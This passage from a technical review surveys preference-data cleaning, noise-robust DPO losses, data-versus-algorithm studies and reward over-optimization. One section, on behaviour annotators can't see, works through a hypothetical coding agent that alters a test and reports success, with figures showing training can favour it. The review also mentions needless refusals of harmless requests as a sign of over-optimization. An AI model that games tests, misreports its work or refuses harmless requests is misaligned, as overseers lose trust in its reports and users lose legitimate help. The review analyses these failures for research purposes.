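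### Removing or flipping in PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO, using either the original data or a cleaned version. The four datasets ranged from about 8,700 training pairs in HelpSteer2 to 160,800 in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the trained models' responses. These are the average scores for most of the methods:

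| Cleaning method | Anthropic helpful-harmless | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
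| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep prompts with most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs flagged by a majority vote was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Five methods were tested in two versions, one that removed flagged pairs and one that flipped their labels, and removal did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as only a greeting, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them introduced new errors.

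Flipping labels sometimes helps, as it did in the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline, where human judgments had guided the search and most of the reversals were right. The accuracy of the flags probably matters more than the choice of treatment.

The PKU-SafeRLHF column is puzzling. The pairs that all six models reject are a subset of those that a majority rejects, so removing only that subset should give a score between those for no cleaning and majority removal. Instead, it halved the score. The pairs that a majority but not all six models reject may be unusually harmful to training, or results may vary a lot between training runs. Flipping alone can't explain the drop to 3.18, since removing pairs after a unanimous vote gave almost the same result.

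Some of the benefit also has little to do with wrong labels. The tag method kept only 6,000 prompts, selected without using the annotators' choices between responses, yet it clearly raised the score on two datasets. Dropping weak prompts may explain part of the majority vote's success too.

### Other models and training algorithms

Yeh and Li repeated majority removal with four other models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The method raised the average reward for all four on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it for two of them on UltraFeedback and three on HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 and may have had fewer stray errors to remove, while HelpSteer2 is so small that losing data could do more harm.

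With seven other training algorithms, majority removal raised Llama-3 8B's reward in 26 of 28 cases. In one of the exceptions, the HelpSteer2 score fell sharply with the CPO algorithm, from 6.92 to 4.31. The method is a reasonable default for the two datasets where it worked for every model, but developers should test it before using it on other datasets.

### Whether the scoring favours the cleaning

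PrefCleanBench uses reward models to clean the data and another reward model to score the resulting policy. If they all give higher scores to tidy formatting, for example, cleaning with a committee of reward models would make the policy's responses tidier and raise its score, whether or not people liked the responses better. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, one of which is from the QRM family, as is a model on the committee.

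The results suggest that the gains from majority removal don't come only from preferences the scorer shares with the committee. Majority removal raised the score in seven of eight checks, and the exception came from the QRM scorer, the one most likely to favour it. Majority flipping provides stronger evidence, because it lowered the score on three of the four datasets even though it leaves no label that contradicts the committee's majority. If the scorer simply rewarded agreement with the committee, flipping should have done about as well as removal.

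GPT-4o also both cleans data and judges each model trained on cleaned data against the one trained on uncleaned data, using 200 prompts. The models whose data GPT-4o had cleaned did not do especially well in these comparisons. A bigger problem is that the published "win-tie rate" counts ties as successes. If two equally good models tied on 30% of prompts, each would have a rate of 65%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping labels after a majority vote gave a rate of 55%, which looks like a slight improvement, although the average reward had halved.

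People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on only 50 items, all from Anthropic's data and all for majority removal. Yeh and Li report strong agreement between people and GPT-4o. They acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't tell how many errors each method caught or how many good labels it discarded. So the benchmark is decent evidence that majority removal changes models in ways that several reward models score higher, but much weaker evidence that people would notice the change.

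### Correcting the loss

A developer who doesn't trust any judge to find the errors can allow for them in training. Write L(c, r) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L(r, c) for the loss with the two responses swapped. Label smoothing mixes them:

L_smooth = (1 − ε) · L(c, r) + ε · L(r, c)

This treats each recorded winner as if it had won only a share 1 − ε of the votes. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead:

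L_corrected = [(1 − ε) · L(c, r) − ε · L(r, c)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let T be the loss under the true order and F the loss under the reverse. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, and the numerator is then (1 − ε)T − εF. It is wrong with probability ε, and the numerator is then (1 − ε)F − εT. Averaging over the two cases cancels the F terms and leaves (1 − 2ε)T. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives T, the loss clean labels would have given.

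For a true preference of 90% and ε = 0.2, the losses lead to these fits when there are many labels:

| Training loss | Preference learned | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| Ordinary loss, noisy labels | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed loss, noisy labels | 64% | 0.59 |
| Corrected loss, noisy labels | 90% | 2.20 |

Label smoothing moves the average label further from the truth, but it helps by limiting how strongly a large network fits any single label. This matters because most pairs have only one label, which the network can memorize.

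The corrected loss has the opposite weakness, because it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to each pair's weight in DPO, or one third at ε = 0.2. The weight no longer falls towards zero, so a mislabelled pair keeps pushing the policy the wrong way. This does no harm on average if enough similar pairs are labelled correctly to outweigh it. But a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the gap between the two responses in every pair, including the mislabelled ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this by assuming limits on the model's outputs.

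They tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to supply the true labels, and flipped 40% of the 10,000 labels at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.88, smoothing 0.83, and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the correction raised it to 0.94. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but the noise was exactly the kind the method assumes.

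The evidence from real labels is mixed. On Anthropic's data without added noise, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that the corrected loss improved Llama-2 7B's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. In PrefCleanBench, however, Llama-3 8B scored lower with the corrected loss than with ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, including 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's data. The two experimental settings differed in many ways, and an unsuitable ε could explain the lower scores.

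### Estimating the flip rate

Nobody knows the right ε for a real dataset. For Anthropic's data, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and got the best results with 0.1. If every pair had one right answer, the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers would imply an ε of about 0.25. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flagged 39% of the labels with an automatic error detector.

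The 39% figure is probably too high. The detector examined 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs that Yeh and Li list, which suggests that it treated each response separately as good or bad. A poor response that beat a worse one would then be labeled "good" and look like an error, although the original comparison was correct.

These differences in ε can change the corrected estimate substantially. If 70% of the labels favour coffee, the correction estimates the true preference as (0.7 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 75% at ε = 0.1, 90% at ε = 0.25, and an impossible 141% at ε = 0.39.

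Other losses give less weight to suspicious pairs, but they also depend on assumptions about the noise. *PORT* (2026) includes a method called Dr. DPO in this group. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's data with labels flipped according to response length, and it did worse than ordinary DPO when at least 20% of the labels were flipped. Yan and colleagues leave the labels unchanged. They train several reward estimates, then optimize the policy against a mixture of the most confident estimate and the worst case.

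### SelectiveRM and CleanRM

Two methods from 2026 drop the assumption that every item has the same flip rate. Both train reward models on single responses labelled good or bad, so neither has been shown to work on preference pairs.

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, looks for labels that clash with the model's predictions for similar text. It matches labelled examples to predictions at the lowest total cost, where matching example i to prediction j costs

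‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

The first term is the distance in meaning between the two texts, and the second is the loss between i's label and the model's prediction for j. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the examples, ideally about one minus the noise rate, and trains on those, whereas ordinary optimal transport would have to match them all. If four of five near-identical responses are labeled "good" and one is labeled "bad", matching the "bad" one would give a high total for the two terms, so at κ = 0.8 the method leaves it out.

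Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in the main tests. These could come from expert checks or repeated annotation. A network estimates two rates for each item, the probability μ that a truly good response has the label "bad" and the probability ν of the reverse. It adjusts them until the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones on similar text. The reward model then trains on a version of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss that uses each item's own rates. For an item labelled "good", the corrected loss is

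[(1 − ν) · ℓ(good) − μ · ℓ(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = ν = ε, this has the same form as the corrected DPO loss.

The CleanRM paper compares both methods under artificial noise whose rate varied between items. The results are R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. It is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
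|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all items | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, the best rival with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a rate for each item clearly helped, since using a single rate for all items removed most of the gain. The lead over the best rival was much smaller. Policies trained with CleanRM's scores were also safer. On HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.79 after training with CleanRM, compared with 0.67 after training with an uncorrected reward model.

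In both papers, the researchers treated the original labels as correct and then corrupted them. The error detector had flagged only 1–6% of the labels in these three datasets, so there may have been little real noise to correct. The experiments show that the methods can undo much of the damage from the added errors, but not that either method would improve a reward model trained on the datasets as published. CleanRM's trusted labels were also correct by definition, whereas real experts disagree and can share biases with the annotators they check.

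### Honest disagreement treated as noise

The CleanRM paper illustrates noise with two reasonable responses, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. It assumes that the practical one is better and that annotators who choose sympathy introduce errors. But those annotators may actually prefer sympathy, in which case removing the noise removes their opinion from the dataset.

Both kinds of remedy carry this risk. If 30 of 100 annotators choose tea and a committee of reward models prefers coffee, removal deletes all 30 votes for tea. SelectiveRM would tend to discard them because they contradict most labels on similar text. The corrected DPO loss keeps them in the data, but at ε = 0.3 it estimates that 100% of people prefer coffee. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary DPO already skews models towards the majority by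 assuming uniform preferences. This kind of correction would add to that skew. Yeh and Li also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

Cleaning leaves a record, so a developer can read the removed pairs, check whose votes they were and put some back, whereas a corrected loss spreads its effect over every pair. Cleaning is also fairly cheap. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o could check Anthropic's whole dataset for about $350, and that the committee would need less than six hours on four high-end GPUs. But cleaning requires a judge that is more reliable than the annotators, and a judge that shares their bias towards long answers will delete labels that correctly favoured short ones. A corrected loss requires a good estimate of how often and where annotators make mistakes, but no judge.

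The remedies can also work together. In PrefCleanBench, removing pairs by majority vote before training with the corrected loss raised the score on all four datasets, including from 4.24 to 5.39 on Anthropic's data. A developer who combines them should estimate ε again after cleaning, because the old value would correct for errors that are no longer there.

Removal is easiest to justify when someone can check the answer, or when both responses are bad. For questions of taste, collecting several votes on the same pair is safer than either remedy. If 30 of 100 people choose tea, and most of them choose it again a week later, their votes are not errors.

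## Whether better data or better algorithms matter more

A developer who finds wrong labels can clean the dataset or change the loss function. Developers can also address most other problems with human feedback by improving either the data or the training, but few have the resources to do everything.

Yeh and colleagues argue that better data matters more because the standard methods only work as intended if the labels record what people prefer. If the labels are flawed, a better algorithm fits the flaws more closely. For example, if annotators favour longer responses, any loss that fits their labels well will teach the model to prefer length, and better optimization cannot recover judgments that are missing from the labels.

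The case for algorithms is that labels alone don't determine a policy. In the drinks example, the same votes produce a 70% preference for coffee or an almost total one, depending on β. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs that were correctly labeled in favor of refusals, the model refused less often. A fixed dataset contains no judgments about responses that nobody sampled, so an algorithm has to explore to find those responses. A reward model only approximates human judgment, so developers have to decide how hard to optimize against it.

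Both arguments are partly right, because training needs adequate data and an adequate algorithm. The dispute is about whether data or algorithms currently limit models more.

### Varying both in one study

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

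They first ran DPO separately on 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback did best, raising the average score from 56.8 to 61.0. A set of Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 did worst, lowering the average to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Scores for factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset.

UltraFeedback's labels worked slightly better when they averaged separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness than when they used one overall rating (61.0 against 60.3). HelpSteer, which also has separate ratings, did about as well as Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with one-seventeenth as many pairs.

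Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labels for both and at most 60,908 pairs:

| Preference data | Average, DPO → PPO | Truthfulness, DPO → PPO | Safety, DPO → PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 → 57.3 | 56.2 → 54.2 | 92.0 → 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 → 55.9 | 58.5 → 55.8 | 67.3 → 79.4 |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 57.8 → 57.9 | 60.0 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 92.8 |
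| Nectar (model-labelled rankings) | 58.4 → 58.7 | 68.1 → 60.1 | 93.3 → 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 → 62.2 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 91.9 → 91.8 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO with every dataset, and the overall difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant. Its largest gain was in coding (2.9 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Some differences with individual datasets were much larger. With the Chatbot Arena votes, PPO scored 12 points higher than DPO on safety, so choosing PPO did a lot to limit the damage from unsuitable data. With Nectar, PPO scored 8 points lower on truthfulness.

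The study is best known for two figures in its summary. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites both as evidence that data quality dominates, but they have different baselines. The 8-point gain is over the model before preference training, whereas PPO's 2.5-point lead is over a model trained with DPO. A fairer comparison uses the average scores in the table, and it still puts data well ahead. Changing the dataset moves the average by up to 6.3 points with either algorithm, while changing the algorithm moves it by at most 1.2.

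Better reward models improved the policy surprisingly little. Training the 13B reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 with the original reward model. A 70B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average to 62.8, mostly because the policy did better at mathematics.

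New prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. With prompts from the training set of GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, and a 70B reward model, the policy's accuracy on that test reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix didn't raise the overall average. When the researchers repeated the work with Llama 3 8B, the added prompts lowered it from 65.8 to 58.9. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead of PPO on Llama 3, but the results table shows PPO ahead by 64.9 to 64.1.)

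### Variants of the loss

PPO and DPO are very different procedures, but much algorithmic research is about smaller changes, such as a new version of the DPO loss. Lambert considers the choice among these variants "far less important than the initial model and the data used".

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each one five times. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO. The paper estimates that changing the loss shifts results by about 1 percentage point, changing the whole training method by about 10, and changing model size by about 50. It compares this with a 2018 finding that most published variants of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, didn't beat the original under controlled conditions.

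The significance test was very strict, though. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8% with a spread of 2.3 points. If the other variants' scores differ as much from run to run, one of them would have to lead by about 6 points to pass the test with five runs each, so a real improvement of 2 points would usually go undetected. The low estimate of the loss function's effect is based more on how close the scores are than on the lack of a significant winner.

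The starting model can matter more than either the data or the algorithm. Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO on their five open datasets with the same training settings. Depending on the dataset, a Llama model's average score ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, and a Qwen model's from 57.0 to 59.6. But the Qwen model already averaged 56.6 before DPO, which was higher than the Llama model's best score, although both had been trained on the same demonstrations.

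Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among reward models built on Gemma-2-27B. Their own earlier model, trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, had the best average over seven benchmarks, ahead of every version with a modified loss. They warn that this applies only to one model series. Another 27B Gemma reward model averaged 71.0, just below their model's 71.2, and did better on three of the benchmarks.

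By contrast, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters averaged 70.9 after training on the new curated data with the same standard loss. That is an impressive result for data, but the small model came from a newer family and trained on 26 million pairs, so better labels can't explain all of it.

### Equal settings and equal tuning

Comparing methods under the same settings can favour whichever method those settings suit. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and β, whose best values have to be found separately for each model, dataset and benchmark. The usual shortcut is to choose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs, but that loss only weakly predicts which settings do best on benchmarks.

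The choice of training settings weakens the evidence on both sides. Djuhera and colleagues used fixed settings, so some of the differences they found between datasets may reflect which data suited those settings. On the algorithm side, people who invent a loss have good reason to tune it carefully and may spend less effort tuning the older methods they compare it with.

SimPO is a popular variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages a response's log probability over its length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that SimPO consistently beats DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison of 20 variants. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes another loss and reports that it beats SimPO's best results from several rounds of careful tuning. This is a stronger comparison than one with default settings, but it comes from the method's inventors. On one Llama model, the new loss was also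 slightly worse than another method, AlphaDPO.

### The range of options tried

Even with perfect tuning, an experiment measures only how much the datasets it tested differ, not how much data matters in general. Ivison and colleagues tried 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options. If dataset quality and algorithm quality were normally distributed with the same spread, the gap among 14 would be, on average, about three times the gap between two.

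That alone doesn't explain the result. The PPO comparison used five datasets, which should roughly double the gap between the best and worst, but the actual gap was nine times PPO's average lead. Which datasets are included matters as well as how many. Without the Chatbot Arena votes, the range under DPO falls from 6.3 points to 4.3. A developer choosing between Nectar and UltraFeedback can gain only 2.6 points, about twice what switching to PPO gained with UltraFeedback.

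Including a badly chosen β in the comparison of algorithms would widen the range of results across algorithms. With the Gemma reward models, neither the data nor the algorithms had much room to vary. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

The choice between better data and better algorithms also depends on cost. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times DPO's. A developer with cheap computing and expensive annotators might reasonably prefer a small gain from PPO to a larger one from new labels. None of these studies reports the improvement per dollar.

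### Evidence for online training

The best evidence for algorithms comes from online methods, which sample new responses from the policy as it changes. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy DPO, which trains on fresh samples, with learning from a fixed set drawn from the initial policy. They proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the error of on-policy DPO shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds if each round has enough data, while any method limited to the initial samples learns more slowly. On-policy DPO also did better in their experiments.

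Suppose the initial model gives the best answer to a prompt 1% of the time. A pair of samples then has about a 2% chance of including it. If one round of training raises the answer's probability to 10%, a new pair has a 19% chance of including it, and at 50% the chance is 75%. Each round therefore makes the next round's labels more informative, whereas the chance stays at about 2% in a fixed dataset of pairs from the initial model.

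Here people or some other reliable source labels the new responses, whereas in ordinary RLHF a reward model trained on the original labels scores them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that in ordinary RLHF the new samples add no information about human preferences, because the scores derive entirely from the old data. In theory, a developer could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling at all, but online training usually works better in practice.

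A plausible reason is that recognizing a good answer is easier to learn than producing one. The labels may be enough to train a decent judge, while training a policy directly would take many more. The developer can then use computation to generate extra samples and use the judge to improve the policy's answers.

Earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues are consistent with this. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes them, policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two responses people preferred but worse at writing responses, and the gap remained with different loss functions and larger models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* attributes the online advantage largely to better coverage. But according to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the same experiments showed that the coverage and quality of the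 offline data couldn't convincingly explain the difference. If so, collecting a better fixed dataset wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

Reinforcement learning's practical advantage over DPO methods may be small. Lambert describes DPO methods as "a hair behind" and notes that developers of leading models still use them because simpler training lets them try new data faster.

### Where the distinction breaks down

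In online training, it is also hard to say what counts as data. In Song's formula for a preference dataset, a strategy S produces the responses and an evaluator E judges them. In online DPO, S is the current policy. A higher learning rate changes the policy, which then produces different responses for the next round's dataset. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such methods between training on fixed comparisons and full reinforcement learning, and adds that they are still limited by what the model produces.

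With AI feedback, E is also a model, with its own training data and loss. When a developer retrains the reward model on better labels, the improvement in the reward model's data also changes the policy's objective.

Some changes to training can be described either as a more robust algorithm or as a different way of preparing data. For example, the smoothed DPO loss with ε = 0.2 gives the same result as ordinary DPO on a dataset with four copies of every pair as labelled and one copy reversed.

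Better data can also require a new algorithm. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators say that both responses are bad, but the DPO loss requires a chosen response, so it cannot use this label. They therefore call for joint work on data and algorithms. Asking which part of a particular pipeline is failing seems more useful than ranking the two approaches in general.

### Over-optimization of a reward model

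Better comparisons make a reward model more accurate but never perfect, and training a policy against it exploits the remaining errors. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimized policy keeps earning higher scores even on new prompts, while its responses get worse in ways the scores don't reflect. Typical signs are stock phrases, needless apologies and refusals of harmless requests, such as one asking how to "kill" a Linux process.

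Bai and colleagues divided their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones. When they drew n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the true quality followed

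R = d · (a − b · d), where d = √D_KL

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that improvement. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. In both cases quality rises and then falls, although the smaller reward model's score may still be rising.

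The first formula also shows why neither approach always matters more. Take a = 1, and suppose that better labels halve b:

| Distance d | Quality at b = 0.25 | Quality at b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | −8.00 | 0.00 |

A developer at d = 1 with the weaker reward model gains 0.25 points by optimizing further, to d = 2, and only 0.125 from better labels. At d = 4, better labels add 2 points, while going back to d = 2 adds 1. Better labels move the peak to a higher d, but by d = 8 the entire gain from optimization is gone even with the better reward model.

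DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization* reports that methods like it still over-optimize. The policy can keep drifting from the reference model without improving, or while getting worse. Developers can use a stronger KL penalty, combine several reward models or stop training early. Lambert doesn't expect any of these to remove the problem, because the reward is always a learned approximation.

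Choosing when to stop training is also hard, because different abilities peak at different times. When Ivison and colleagues continued training against the reward model, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions.

### Behaviour that annotators can't see

Annotators can only judge what they can see. Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs by itself, can either fix a bug or alter the test that reveals it, and in both cases reports that the tests pass. An annotator who reads only the report will rate both outcomes the same, however careful they are, and more labels of this kind won't distinguish the two.

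Training can even favour the hidden behaviour. Suppose honest repairs lead to a passing test 60% of the time and tampering does 95% of the time, and annotators give 1 point for reported success and 0 for failure. If the agent has to choose its approach before it knows the result, the exact solution multiplies the odds of tampering by exp(0.35/β). At β = 0.1 that is a factor of about 33, so an agent that originally tampered in 1% of cases would end up tampering in 25%.

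A different loss can't fix this, since tampering itself earns a higher reward. More accurate comparisons help only if the developer changes what annotators see, for example by showing them every file the agent edited. That becomes harder as the work gets longer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people missed many faults even in single programs they had ten minutes to examine.

### Tasks scored by tests and graders

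For many long tasks, developers use automatic checks instead of human comparisons of responses. In September 2026, Lambert described RLHF as one part of post-training, used mainly for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

People have also become less involved in preference training. Most popular DPO datasets now consist of synthetic comparisons. According to Lambert, the 2025 open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen ones and those from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones, so nobody had to judge each pair.

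Automatically scored tasks still depend on human judgment, which people exercise when they write the tests. If a unit test checks only the simplest inputs, a program that handles those and fails on all others gets full marks. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task had this flaw, which better tests would have fixed but no set of preference pairs could have. A version of Yeh and colleagues' point about flawed data therefore applies to tests too.

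A single score also reveals little about an attempt at a long task. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time, it completes the task only 36% of the time, and a failing grade doesn't show which step went wrong. Comparing two complete attempts has the same weakness. Song describes a move towards judging individual steps, which gives the algorithm more to learn from but requires many more judgments.

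Automatic tests don't cover everything people want from a long task. A program can check that code runs, but it can't easily check that the code is what the user had in mind. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that reward models still matter alongside fixed rules.

### Whether benchmark gains measure alignment

Yeh and colleagues define alignment as acting in accordance with human values, preferences and goals. Most comparisons between data and algorithms measure something else. For example, Djuhera and colleagues' average covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions. A model could improve at all of these and still flatter its users or ignore the preferences of a minority.

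Ivison and colleagues' tests come closer to measuring alignment because they include truthfulness and safety. On those two categories alone, PPO's average advantage disappears, since it scores 2.3 points higher than DPO in safety but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Nearly all the safety gain came from the Chatbot Arena data. Data still matters on this narrower measure, but the best dataset no longer stands out, because Nectar and UltraFeedback are practically tied.

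The ranking of whole models can change in the same way. Ivison and colleagues' best 13B model averaged 62.8 over all categories, compared with 57.7 for Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained with its own data and PPO. Both models scored 91.9 for safety. Llama 2 Chat scored higher for truthfulness (88.0 against 72.3), but its overall average was lower, largely because it scored lower for reasoning (24.7 against 53.9).
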